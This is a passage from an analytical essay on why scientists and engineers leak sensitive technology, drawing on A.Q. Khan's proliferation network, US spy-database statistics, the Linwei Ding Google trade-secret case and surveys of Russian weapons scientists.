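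Khan returned to Pakistan out of loyalty and accepted a low salary, but he needed independence and rank to stay. Pakistan first made him an adviser to its Atomic Energy Commission, where he found that the bureaucracy made progress almost impossible, and he threatened to leave. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory and control of uranium enrichment.

### What the network sold

By the mid-1980s Pakistan could make enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Khan's laboratory was replacing its first centrifuge model, the P-1, with the faster P-2, and had P-1 parts to spare. He reportedly ordered twice as many components as Pakistan needed and began to export through the companies and middlemen he had used for buying.

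Iran was the first country known to have bought from the network. In 1987 its officials paid about $3m for a set of designs, according to Corera's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006). Khan's chief lieutenant told Malaysian police that Iran bought P-2 parts for roughly another $3m in the mid-1990s. In between, someone claiming to speak for Khan offered Iraq help with enrichment and a weapon (Wilson Center, *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group Regarding a Letter*, 1990). According to Pollack, the terms were a bomb in about three years for $150m. The Iraqis suspected a trap and did not accept.

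North Korea received centrifuges, drawings and other equipment, at least partly in exchange for missiles that Pakistan wanted. In 1997 Khan agreed to supply Libya with a complete enrichment plant, and his network later added blueprints for a nuclear weapon. Laufer reports that Khan received over $100m from Libya alone. That cannot all have been profit, because the network had to buy what it delivered, and one contract with a Malaysian factory cost $13m.

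### Wealth, and what he wanted it for

Khan did become rich. Pakistani investigators found that he owned several expensive houses and had $8m in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. They also suspected that he took kickbacks from suppliers. The press reported that he also owned vintage cars, property in London and a hotel in Timbuktu named after his wife. Pervez Hoodbhoy, a Pakistani physicist who fought him over university land, called him "greedy for wealth" in Open's *The Instigator*.

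Corera doubts that greed was the main reason for the sales. He argues that Khan could have become very rich from kickbacks on Pakistan's own programme, without the danger of selling abroad. This is a weak argument. People with one source of income often want a second, and for years the sales did not look very dangerous because nobody outside Khan's laboratory supervised it.

Ziauddin (2007) makes a different objection in *The continuing myth of Dr Khan*. He writes that a man who ran such a business for profit should have been among the hundred richest in the world, and Khan was not. Ziauddin thinks the accounts and properties existed to pay for secret imports and reverted to the state when Khan retired. But Khan could have wanted profit and still made only a middling fortune, because his own share of the sales could be small. He received less than a quarter of the proceeds of the 1987 deal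 with Iran, or under $750,000.

Pollack explains Khan's desire for money by how he spent it. As a boy in Bhopal, Khan had seen shopkeepers and doctors stand up when his father, a headmaster, walked past. As an adult he put his name on buildings across Pakistan, paid for the restoration of a conqueror's tomb and listed 63 gold medals on his website. According to a summary of the Pakistani investigation, some of the money from Iran went to his social and educational projects. If Pollack is right, Khan wanted money partly because it bought admiration, so a person who seeks prestige can still care about pay.

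Ziauddin thinks this explanation fails too, because the Pakistani press had praised Khan almost daily since the 1970s, so he had no need to seek more. That may be right, but many famous people want more fame. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, in a dossier that Ziauddin summarises, attributed the Libyan deal partly to Khan's hurt at losing his laboratory. A stronger objection is that he lost it in 2001, four years after the main contract, so injured pride might explain only why he continued.

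### Resentment of the nuclear powers

Corera, who asked many of Khan's associates why he did it, puts most weight on anger at the West. From the late 1970s Western governments tried to stop Pakistan's programme. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison, but an appeals court later overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned. He came to hate the idea of a club of nuclear states that barred others, and by Corera's account he wanted to break it. Khan reportedly told interrogators that more nuclear states would draw Western attention away from Pakistan.

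Others say Khan was serving an Islamic cause. The Daily Star's *AQ Khan, pilfering and the honour of Pathans* reports that a Pakistani government investigation found that ideology, not greed, motivated the transfers to Iran and Libya. Religion cannot explain the transfers to North Korea. A government embarrassed by a national hero would also have been more comfortable blaming ideology than greed.

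Khan's choice of customers and the quality of his goods are evidence against a sincere plan to spread the bomb. The offer to Iraq came just after its long war with Iran, one of his customers. Scott Kemp, a centrifuge expert whom Pollack interviewed, says that Khan knowingly sold incomplete or rejected drawings and broken parts. Khan wrote in 2004 that he had never seriously believed the Iranians and Libyans could master the technology. He was under investigation and had an obvious reason to say so, but if it was true, he was cheating customers he claimed to be helping, which fits a profit motive better than a principled one.

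Pollack suspects that the network had a fourth customer, India. Indian centrifuges closely resemble a design that Khan stole, and one of his suppliers also worked for the Indian programme. If Khan knowingly sold to India, that would be very hard to reconcile with the letter to Bhutto. But the evidence is circumstantial. The supplier seems to have had the designs himself, so he could have sold them without asking Khan.

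### The confession and the denials

On 4 February 2004 Khan appeared on Pakistani television and took full responsibility. Khan (2004) said that the transfers had begun at his behest and that the government had never authorised them. He said he had made errors of judgment in good faith. *Top nuclear scientist takes blame for technology leaks* (Herman, 2004) reports that officials had indicated beforehand that an apology would help him avoid a public prosecution. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

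In 2008 Khan retracted his confession. "I did whatever my government wanted me to do," he told Rondeaux (*Father of Pakistan's Bomb Insists Government Officials Had Role in Proliferation*, 2008). He also denied ever selling secrets or profiting from them (Associated Press, *Pakistani nuclear scientist says he was forced to confess to giving Iran*, 2008). In another interview that year, he said he had only introduced Iran and Libya to Western businesses (AFP, *Disgraced Pakistan atomic scientist AQ Khan recants*, 2008). These statements are hard to reconcile, since only making introductions would hardly amount to doing whatever his government wanted.

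Khan was blaming officials before he confessed, so he did not invent the accusation in 2008. In *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife*, dated 10 December 2003, he says that one general asked him to give Iran drawings and components, and that another, Jehangir Karamat, took $3m from North Korea through him. Khan expected to be arrested and told his wife which journalists to contact, so the letter was not just a private reflection. Karamat has denied any knowledge of the transfers. According to The National's *North Korea bribed Pakistani generals for nuclear bomb secrets says top scientist*, Khan later released a letter dated 1998, apparently from a North Korean official, that mentions the $3m. It supports his story, but it is weaker evidence because he supplied it himself.

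The better evidence on the state's role comes from the individual deals, and it differs between them. Pakistan needed North Korea's missiles, and military personnel travelled there with Khan, so senior officers probably knew at least roughly what he was trading. The sales to Libya look much more like private business. In a book excerpt published by Quartz, Hassan Abbas argues that Khan's dealings with Iran in 1987 followed instructions from Pakistan's military ruler, but that by 1993 the army did not want to help Tehran and the later sales served the interests of Khan and his partners.

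If a general ordered a transfer, we can learn little about Khan's price from his willingness to carry it out. Paying him to refuse would have meant paying him to disobey the state that employed him, and the general could have given the order to someone else.

Even the evidence for Khan's vanity is ambiguous. In 1987 an Indian journalist, Kuldip Nayar, told Khan that an Indian scientist had said Pakistan had no bomb. Khan burst out that it did. Pollack presents this as a proud man unable to keep a secret. Ziauddin calls it a deliberate leak, and The Friday Times' *Abdul Qadeer Khan the sinner and the saint* also describes it as a message the Pakistani government wanted to send. Both may be true, since a government that wanted to leak the news could have done so by introducing a boastful scientist to a reporter.

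### The suppliers

The businessmen around Khan had simpler motives. Drawing on interviews by the journalist Steve Coll, *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) concludes that greed was central for most of the main players, many of them prosperous Westerners. Khan's buyers offered European manufacturers well above the asking price, which also encouraged them to keep quiet. Later the manufacturers looked for customers themselves. European businessmen, not Khan, attended the 1987 meeting with the Iranians, and Corera thinks they largely drove the deal. Another smuggling ring, based in South Africa, supplied both Pakistan and India.

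The suppliers still offered moral reasons. Peter Griffin, a British businessman who supplied Khan for years, told Coll that the world was safer if everybody had "a big stick". Perkovich treats such remarks as rationalisations, and he seems right. But they show that even people who wanted money felt some need to justify themselves.

Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa who allegedly worked on the equipment for Libya, was three years from retirement. He told Coll that if he reported the work, he would probably lose his job and part of his pension, and that no other employer would hire him. Greed does not quite describe this motive. A guaranteed pension for whistleblowers would have removed much of what he feared, and could have changed his decision at fairly low cost.

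Paying the others to stop would have been harder, although they plainly worked for money. They could have kept selling while on a retainer, much as Fuchs spied while on a salary, and they would have run little risk of losing the retainer. MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, links the network to middlemen and companies in more than 20 countries and notes that courts have convicted very few of its members. Corera adds that people convicted over earlier dealings with Khan typically got a year or two in prison, although a contract could be worth millions.

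### When a better offer might have worked

Khan's conduct from 1974 to 1976 is reasonably good evidence that money does not matter, since he volunteered, took a large pay cut and risked prison. His later centrifuge sales are much weaker evidence, because he took the money and used it for many purposes, though getting rich may not have been his main motive.

Nobody tried to keep Khan in Europe, so whether it could have been done is conjecture. The most natural time to try was between 1972 and the summer of 1974, when his supporters were saying that he wanted to settle. FDO could have promoted him and helped him become a Dutch citizen. This might have weakened his ties to Pakistan, but the defeat of 1971 had already embittered him, and India's nuclear test would have happened anyway. Dutch citizenship would also have given him lawful access to more secrets.

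An offer to stay would probably have come too late after Khan met Bhutto in December 1974, because he then had a prime minister's attention and a part in saving his country. By his own account, he was offered a professorship when he left, but he went anyway. In October 1975, FDO tried something like a promotion. When it moved him away from secret work, his superiors told him that the new job was a high priority. Albright thinks he probably did not believe them.

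Early 1976 may have been a better moment than any of these. Khan was unpaid, stuck in a bureaucracy and threatening to leave. FDO had answered his resignation with a warm testimonial, despite the suspicions about him. A senior post in Europe with a promise not to prosecute might conceivably have tempted him back. Pakistan would have kept the drawings and the supplier list but lost the one person who had worked with the machines. But Khan may have threatened to leave only to get his own laboratory, and the Dutch would have been rewarding a man they suspected of spying.

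### Prestige as part of an offer

An employer can give a scientist like Khan the laboratory, title and public credit he wants, but no employer in the Netherlands could have given him a secure Pakistan. A wish for recognition is therefore easier to satisfy than national loyalty, though Khan's career suggests several limits to what recognition can achieve.

FDO could not have made Khan a national hero, especially for secret work, even if it had made him a department head. Pakistan renamed his laboratory after him in 1981 and twice gave him its highest civil award. But the prestige had to come with real authority. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001 and offered him a post as a presidential adviser, nominally a promotion. Khan did not use the title, and his network went on supplying Libya until late 2003.

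Recognition also made him hard to control. Well before the world learned of the sales, Musharraf's investigators had concluded that Khan was corrupt, but Musharraf chose not to confront such a popular man. An employer that makes a scientist famous to keep him may later find him too popular to dismiss.

Prestige is also limited, because much of it depends on being ahead of someone else. Khan's laboratory and Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission fought over funding and credit for years. In the 1990s the commission was developing a missile with Chinese help, and Khan wanted one of his own to remain the country's leading scientist. Corera thinks this rivalry is partly why Khan traded centrifuge technology to North Korea.

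## What spy databases and trials show about motive

A count of many spies is a better guide to how often they act out of loyalty than the cases of Fuchs, Hall and Khan. Since the 1980s, the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office of the US Defense Department, has kept a database of Americans who spied against their own country. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) used it to study 173 people who began spying between 1947 and 2007. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the count to 209.

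Money was clearly the leading motive during the Cold War. Among people who began spying in 1990 or later, money and loyalty to another country or cause are about equally common motives. The Washington Times (2008) reported that American spies were increasingly motivated by ideology rather than money, but the later figures only partly support this.

### How cases and motives enter the database

The database includes anyone convicted of espionage, attempted espionage or conspiracy to commit it. If there was clear evidence of spying, it also includes people who defected, killed themselves before a verdict, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense. Herbig later added people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power who meant to pass it information. The database therefore includes some people never convicted of espionage, such as Katrina Leung, an FBI source on China. A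 judge threw out the case against her because of the prosecutors' conduct, and she pleaded guilty only to tax evasion and lying to the FBI.

Coders work mainly from press reports, biographies and other published accounts, not from interviews with the spies. They record every motive they can find and judge which mattered most. Herbig's categories are money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement, ingratiation (the wish to please someone), coercion, thrills and recognition. Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, so it combines national loyalty with ideology. Robert Kim, a navy computer specialist who helped South Korea, is in the same category as Walter and Gwendolyn Myers, a couple who spied for Cuba because they believed in its revolution.

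A sole motive is the only one known for a person, and a primary motive is the main one of several. The table counts them separately because combining the counts has caused confusion.

| Report and period when spying began | People | Money, sole motive | Money, sole or primary | Divided loyalties, sole motive | Divided loyalties, sole or primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig 2008: 1947–1979 | 66 | 20 | 30 | 7 | 13 |
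| Herbig 2008: 1980–1989 | 70 | 26 | 47 | 4 | 9 |
| Herbig 2008: 1990–2007 | 37 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 17 |
| Herbig 2017: 1947–1979 | 68 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 15 |
| Herbig 2017: 1980–1989 | 74 | 26 | 47 | 3 | 13 |
| Herbig 2017: 1990–2015 | 67 | 7 | 25 | 9 | 24 |

In the 2008 report, 77 people who began spying before 1990 did so solely or primarily for money, and 22 did so because of divided loyalties. Among the 37 who began later, 10 spied for money and 17 because of divided loyalties. Among people with only one motive, 46 in the earlier group spied for money and 11 because of divided loyalties, compared with 1 and 8 in the later group.

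According to the 2008 report's summary, 57% of American spies since 1990 acted solely from divided loyalties. That percentage represents 8 of the 14 spies who had a single motive, and those 8 are 22% of all 37 spies. The Washington Times correctly reported the totals for spies "solely or primarily" motivated by money, but offered them as evidence that money had been a powerful sole motive.

### Why the share of loyal spies rose

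By 2017 the recent group had grown by 30 people, and divided loyalties were no longer a more common motive than money. Money was the sole or primary motive for 25 people and divided loyalties for 24. Some of the additions were spies caught since 2008, but Herbig had also broadened the count to include more leaks, breaches of export controls and thefts of trade secrets. She thinks this broader count helps to explain why divided loyalties became more common as a motive. It probably also added people who wanted money, since people usually break export controls to sell something.

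Loyalty's share rose in the 2017 figures because far fewer people began spying for money. Dividing the figures by the length of each period shows that in the 1980s about 1.3 people a year began spying mainly out of divided loyalties, and 4.7 a year mainly for money. From 1990 to 2015 both rates were slightly under one a year, so spying out of divided loyalties, if anything, also became rarer. Some recent spies are presumably still undiscovered, so the true recent rates are higher.

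The sharp decline in spying for money may have had more to do with the buyers than with the spies. Herbig's 2008 report traces three-quarters of the spying that began in the 1980s to Soviet customers, and about 15% of the later spying to Russia. The four Americans who made at least a million dollars from spying all began before 1990. If spying for money declined because a rich buyer had gone, a rival state willing to pay well for AI secrets could bring it back.

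### Spies who received nothing

The share of spies who received no payment also rose. In the 2008 report, it went from 34% before 1980 to 59% in the 1980s and 81% since 1990. The 81% covers only the 27 recent spies whose payments Herbig could establish, five of whom had received money. With the extra cases in 2017, the share since 1990 fell to 68%.

Unlike Fuchs, many unpaid spies did not refuse payment. The authorities caught 46 of the 94 unpaid spies in the 2017 report before they could hand anything over, so these spies never had a chance to be paid. Another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and didn't seek money. None of the 11 people in the 2008 report who began spying after 2000 was paid, but five had hoped to be.

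The 24 who didn't seek money are about one in nine of all 209 spies. This is a minimum, because some of those caught early may also have been indifferent to money.

People can also want money for different reasons. In the 2008 report, debt played a part in roughly a third of cases in every period, and greed in about a tenth or fewer. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began spying to pay off $50,000 of debts and made over a million dollars. He later said that the money had mattered because it showed he "was not a failure." Recognition was a motive for only two people who began spying before 1980, but for 18 who began in 1990 or later. An inclusion payment could clear a debt, and a good post could help someone who feels like a failure, if it came early enough.

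Payment might not satisfy would-be spies for long. Brian Regan, a US Air Force intelligence analyst, owed more than $50,000 on his credit cards when he prepared to sell secrets to Iraq and Libya, but he asked for $13m. He was also angry that he would get a small pension after twenty years of service while film stars and athletes made millions.

### Who is missing from the count

The database includes only spies whose spying became known. Investigators can notice sudden wealth, so unpaid spies may be harder to catch, and the count may understate loyalty as a motive. But investigators probably look harder at people with foreign ties, which would make the count overstate loyalty, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

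Few of these spies resembled AI researchers. In the 2008 report, 34 of the 172 people whose occupation Herbig could classify worked in scientific or professional jobs. Many of the others were young servicemen, especially in the 1980s. One of the closer matches is Ben-Ami Kadish, a mechanical engineer at a US Army weapons laboratory. Between 1979 and 1985 he lent classified documents to an Israeli official, who photographed them in Kadish's basement. Kadish took no money and told the court he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States.

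A more serious gap is that the database covers only American citizens. A joint project would offer inclusion payments to a rival state's researchers, most of whom would be foreign nationals. PERSEREC would leave such people out even if they confessed, as it did with Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese intelligence officer who pleaded guilty to helping an American spy ring.

Coding motives also requires judgment. Frederick Hamilton, a research technician in the US defence attaché's office in Peru, gave Ecuador secret reports on the Peruvian military because he thought this would prevent a war. Herbig presented him as an example of divided loyalties in 2008, but in 2017 she discussed him among people who spied to please someone else. He may have had both motives. With only 24 people in a category, a few such decisions can change which motive ranks first. Herbig acknowledges that ranking motives from published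 sources is subjective, and that spies tend to recall their own intentions generously.

Like the case histories, the database also leaves out people with the same debts or loyalties who stayed honest.

### Why the figures do not justify suspicion by origin

In the 2017 report, 23 of the 67 recent spies are naturalised citizens. Divided loyalties played some part for 17 of those 23, compared with 13 of the 44 spies born in the United States. These figures give a project almost no reason to distrust any particular researcher born abroad, because they are shares of spies, and the United States has millions of naturalised citizens, of whom the report counts 23 as spies over 26 years.

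The difficulty is greatest when spies are rare. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 researchers would pass secrets to a rival, and a screening test catches 80% of the guilty but wrongly flags 5% of the innocent. The test would correctly flag 8 researchers and wrongly flag about 500 of the other 9,990. Fewer than one in sixty of the people flagged would be guilty, and two of the ten guilty researchers would be missed.

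Birthplace would be a much worse test. Suppose 2,000 of the researchers come from the rival state, including five of the ten who pass secrets. Those 2,000 would be four times as likely to pass secrets as their colleagues, but flagging them all would produce 1,995 false alarms and miss the other five.

Screening by descent would also miss the people a foreign service recruits because nobody suspects them. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who had come from Taiwan, collected American military information for China. He had no secrets of his own, so he bought them from two defence officials, a retired Air Force officer and a Navy veteran. He let the Navy veteran, Gregg Bergersen, believe the information was going to Taiwan. Screening people of Chinese descent would have picked out Kuo but neither official.

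The harm done by false alarms depends on what follows them. A project might reasonably make 500 discreet checks to catch eight spies, but 500 police investigations would be a disaster. During the first Trump administration, the US Justice Department ran a programme against Chinese espionage called the China Initiative. Under it, the department prosecuted a series of academics of Chinese origin, and most of the prosecutions failed, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026). The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022.

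One of the failures was the case against Anming Hu, whom prosecutors accused of defrauding NASA over research grants. The judge acquitted him and found no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Hu's lawyer said that the FBI had gone looking for Chinese economic espionage and "concocted a crime where one did not exist." The lawyer was not a neutral source, but the judge's finding supports at least the second part of his claim. Such cases may also make innocent researchers want to leave, the opposite of what the authorities intend.

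### Linwei Ding's start-up

Prosecutors had a much stronger case against Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer who took confidential files from Google, but two years of litigation have not settled whether he meant to help China.

Ding finished college in Dalian in 2010, moved to California at 23 and joined Google in 2019. He worked on the systems that link thousands of chips so they can train one large AI model. In 2020 he began writing to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies over the next two years. One company thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. Another worried that Google built so much of its own infrastructure that its engineers might adapt badly elsewhere.

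In the spring of 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, and the two first spoke in May. On 21 May, Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal account. He had copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into a notes app and converted the notes to PDFs, which removed the markings Google's monitoring software checked for. By the following spring he had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said the files contained 105 trade secrets.

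Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted. That August, Yuan asked him to brief the company's engineers on Google's internal library and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was after a person had left the job. The law makes a similar distinction between trade secrets and general know-how. Ding evidently understood the distinction, and by then he had already uploaded nearly 600 documents.

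After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the two men planned a business that would build computing clusters for large AI models. They sought $5m to $8m, but three leading investment firms turned them down. Ding resigned from Rongshu in April 2023 and applied to MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator in Beijing. His named referee was a Google vice-president who had never met him. Prosecutors said that Ding had set up the referee's email address himself, and had downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a planned reference call.

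In October Ding registered a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to The Wire China, he met with a state-owned group in Shanghai, which he said was willing to invest 10m yuan, and with officials of a government technology zone in Chongqing. In November he told an audience in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms on this scale. He was still a Google employee, and an intern was swiping his badge at the California office at his request.

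In early December Ding applied to a Shanghai district's talent programme. He wrote that he planned to build his platform there, "helping China to develop world class compute infrastructure capability." On 8 December a Google investigator asked him about some uploaded files. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator then closed the case. Google learned of the Beijing presentation about three weeks later, from someone outside the company. FBI agents broke down Ding's door on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to China.

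### What the judge decided about his intent

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not have to prove China sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

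Chhabria had doubts about these counts from the beginning. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In another pretrial ruling, he let the charges proceed because there was evidence that Ding wanted to work with government bodies. But he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing," according to PYMNTS.

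His rulings after the verdict were consistent with this. On 29 June 2026 he upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. By the autumn of 2023, he found, the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

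Timing also mattered, because Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023 and his dealings with state bodies began that September or October. Prosecutors argued that he could have had the whole plan in mind from May 2022, and that he had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, after those dealings began. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury the download was itself a theft. If they had, the espionage counts might have been harder to dismiss, so the acquittal partly reflects how they presented the case.

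The legal test is also a poor measure of loyalty. An engineer who sold stolen files to a Chinese ministry purely for money would be guilty of economic espionage, while a patriot who used the same files to start a private company, hoping to make China stronger, might not be. So neither Ding's original convictions nor his acquittal proves whether he felt loyal to China.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious"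 and that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### What a patriotic sentence in an application proves

Ding's line about helping China is the most direct statement of loyalty in the case, but it is weak evidence of his motive. He was seeking support from a Chinese district government, and applicants for public money everywhere explain how their work will benefit the public. The Justice Department also alleged that he showed his employees slides citing Chinese policies in favour of a domestic AI industry. A founder who wanted state customers would have done that whether or not he was loyal to China.

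Such a sentence should change our minds very little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 95% of sincere patriots would include it in an application of this kind, and so would 80% of people who only want the money. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that Ding was a patriot before reading it should raise that to about 23% afterward.

Personal sacrifice is much better evidence of motive. Fuchs turned down money, and Khan took a large pay cut to return to Pakistan. Ding made no comparable sacrifice. He spent two years looking for a better job, accepted a salary and a title, and then sought investors for his own company. State bodies came into his plans late, as partners and customers.

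His private messages suggest the same thing. When an employee posted a photograph of the team on a train, Ding replied that such pictures would become historic, like those of Google or Apple. Another colleague compared their situation to that of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who left America in the 1950s and became a national hero in China. "Haha let's stop this topic right here," Ding answered. Perhaps he was only being careful about what he put in writing, since he had just joked that he would not dare go back to the United States for a while.

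After the search, Ding told FBI agents that he had taken the notes "only for my career." The judge kept this interview out of the trial because the agents had not read him his rights. Someone who feared an espionage charge would also be expected to give that answer. But it fits what he was doing before he knew anyone was watching, and prosecutors themselves told the jury that he stole partly to make himself rich. Ambition best explains the known facts, though some national feeling quite possibly played a part too.

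### Whether better pay would have kept Ding honest

If Ding mainly wanted success, an inclusion payment might have worked on him. He had started looking for other work within about a year of joining Google, and in China he sought a senior title and then a company of his own. A larger role at Google might have appealed to him. Rongshu's salary probably did not attract him, because $168,000 a year was unlikely to be more than a Google engineer in California already earned.

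By late 2023, however, he would have weighed any raise against the value of his company. MiraclePlus's standard terms were $300,000 for a 7% stake, which would value Zhisuan at about $4.3m on paper. Google could have matched that for one engineer, but hardly for everyone who might think of starting a company.

Ding also didn't have to choose between the two. He kept his Google job for 19 months after his first upload. As with the loyal researcher in the earlier model, a higher salary would have deterred him only if he had a good chance of being caught.

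For most of this time, Ding had little reason to expect that anyone would catch him. Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day but missed his. Google also failed to notice that his laptop was connecting from China while his badge was opening doors in California. Comparing the laptop and badge records would have cost far less than outbidding his start-up.

The files may have been worth less to a Chinese company than their number suggests. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anyone, or had opened them after uploading them to his personal account. An expert for the defence testified that nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 alleged secrets. The defence was paying the expert, but the opinion fits what is known about tacit knowledge. If the expert was right, China stood to gain more from Ding's return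 than from his files, and he could lawfully have returned without them at any time.

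## What Russian weapons scientists said when surveyed

Unlike case histories and spy databases, surveys can include people who never passed on their knowledge. The most useful is Ball and Gerber's, which compared Russian scientists who had received Western grants with those who had not. The grant holders were about half as likely to say they would consider working in a "rogue" state. This is probably the best evidence that paying scientists makes them less willing to transfer their expertise.

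### Life on $50 a month

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, director of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, killed himself. His employees had not been paid for more than five months and were "close to starvation", according to PONARS Eurasia.

The fullest figures on these towns come from *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Tikhonov, a Russian social scientist, surveyed experts in five nuclear towns, including Snezhinsk, and at three missile enterprises. He gained access to areas still closed to Western scholars (RFE/RL 2001).

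In the nuclear towns, more than 62% of employees earned less than $50 a month. Among the experts, 58% had second jobs and 89% said their living conditions had worsened since 1992. Yet only 14% wanted to work outside Russia, and 6% were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent did not see why the destination mattered if the job paid: "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing."

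Experts in the nuclear towns were poorer than those at the missile enterprises, but fewer of them wanted to emigrate. At the missile enterprises, only 28% of the experts had second jobs and 67% reported an economic decline, but 25% wanted to emigrate and 21% said they would work in another country's military complex. This suggests that hardship was not the only thing that affected whether experts wanted to leave, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed and people in closed nuclear towns may have been more careful about what they told an interviewer.

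### The survey of 600 scientists

Tikhonov's figures show how many experts wanted to leave, but not whether Western money changed their minds. Ball and Gerber set out to test that in 2002 and 2003. Ball presented the results in a lecture in December 2004, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

The survey covered just over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so they chose scientists elsewhere whose fields could relate to weapons. The sample therefore leaves out the people at the centre of the nuclear programme, whom Western governments worried about most. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12% had applied and been turned down, and 38% had never applied.

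The main question was whether the scientists would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their own field. Such work might involve weapons of mass destruction, but saying yes did not mean agreeing to build them. A biologist, for example, might have been thinking of a university post in Tehran.

Overall, 21% were willing to consider it. The figure was 12% among grant holders and 25% among everyone else. These numbers do not quite fit together, since two groups of equal size would average 18.5%. Weighting or missing answers might explain the difference, which hardly affects the comparison between the groups.

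Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. With about 300 people in each group, the usual margin of error gives a true difference of roughly 7 to 19 percentage points. The margin should be somewhat wider, because colleagues at the same institute tend to think alike.

Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing than the others, which is mildly reassuring about the people the survey could not reach.

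### Whether the grants made the difference

Scientists did not receive the grants at random. Winning one required a good research record and probably a wish to work with Westerners, and scientists with those traits might have refused to work for Iran even without a grant. Statistical controls can remove the effect of differences in age, sex and city, but not of anything the researchers did not measure.

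Ball found that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants. Winning a Russian grant also takes ability, so ability alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the winners of Western grants may have been friendlier to the West from the start. Rejected applicants for Western grants would make a better comparison group, since they had also wanted Western money, but there were only about 70 of them.

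Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. Suppose that grants have no effect, and that 5% of scientists with good prospects in the West would consider working for a rogue state, compared with 32% of those without. To produce Ball's figures, about three-quarters of the grant holders would need to have good prospects, but only a quarter of the other scientists. That is possible, but weaker selection would mean that grants account for some of the gap.

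Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, avoided the problem by studying a different programme. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union $500 each, about a year's salary. Applicants needed at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Ganguli could therefore compare scientists who just reached the threshold with those who just missed it, since the two groups should have differed only in the grant.

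The $500 payment more than doubled the number of papers these scientists published and kept some of them from leaving science, especially outside Moscow. It seems to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. A further $1,000 for the research teams of the best scientists seems to have increased emigration, probably because it kept the team leaders productive enough to find jobs abroad later.

This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but it concerns a different kind of move, since the recipients were basic scientists, not weapons designers. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) lists Germany, Israel and the United States as the main destinations of scientists who emigrated in 1992 and 1993. Ganguli's result on the team grants is still a warning for a joint project, because support that makes researchers more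 productive also makes them more attractive to other employers, which here would include the home state.

### Who paid, and who was answering

The US State Department paid for Ball and Gerber's survey through its ISTC programme to find out whether its own grants were working. Ball, an analyst at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, concluded that "the programs work" and should go on receiving adequate funding. The survey's finding that a fifth of scientists would consider working for a rogue state might not have pleased a sponsor that wanted only good news, but it also supports the case for a bigger budget.

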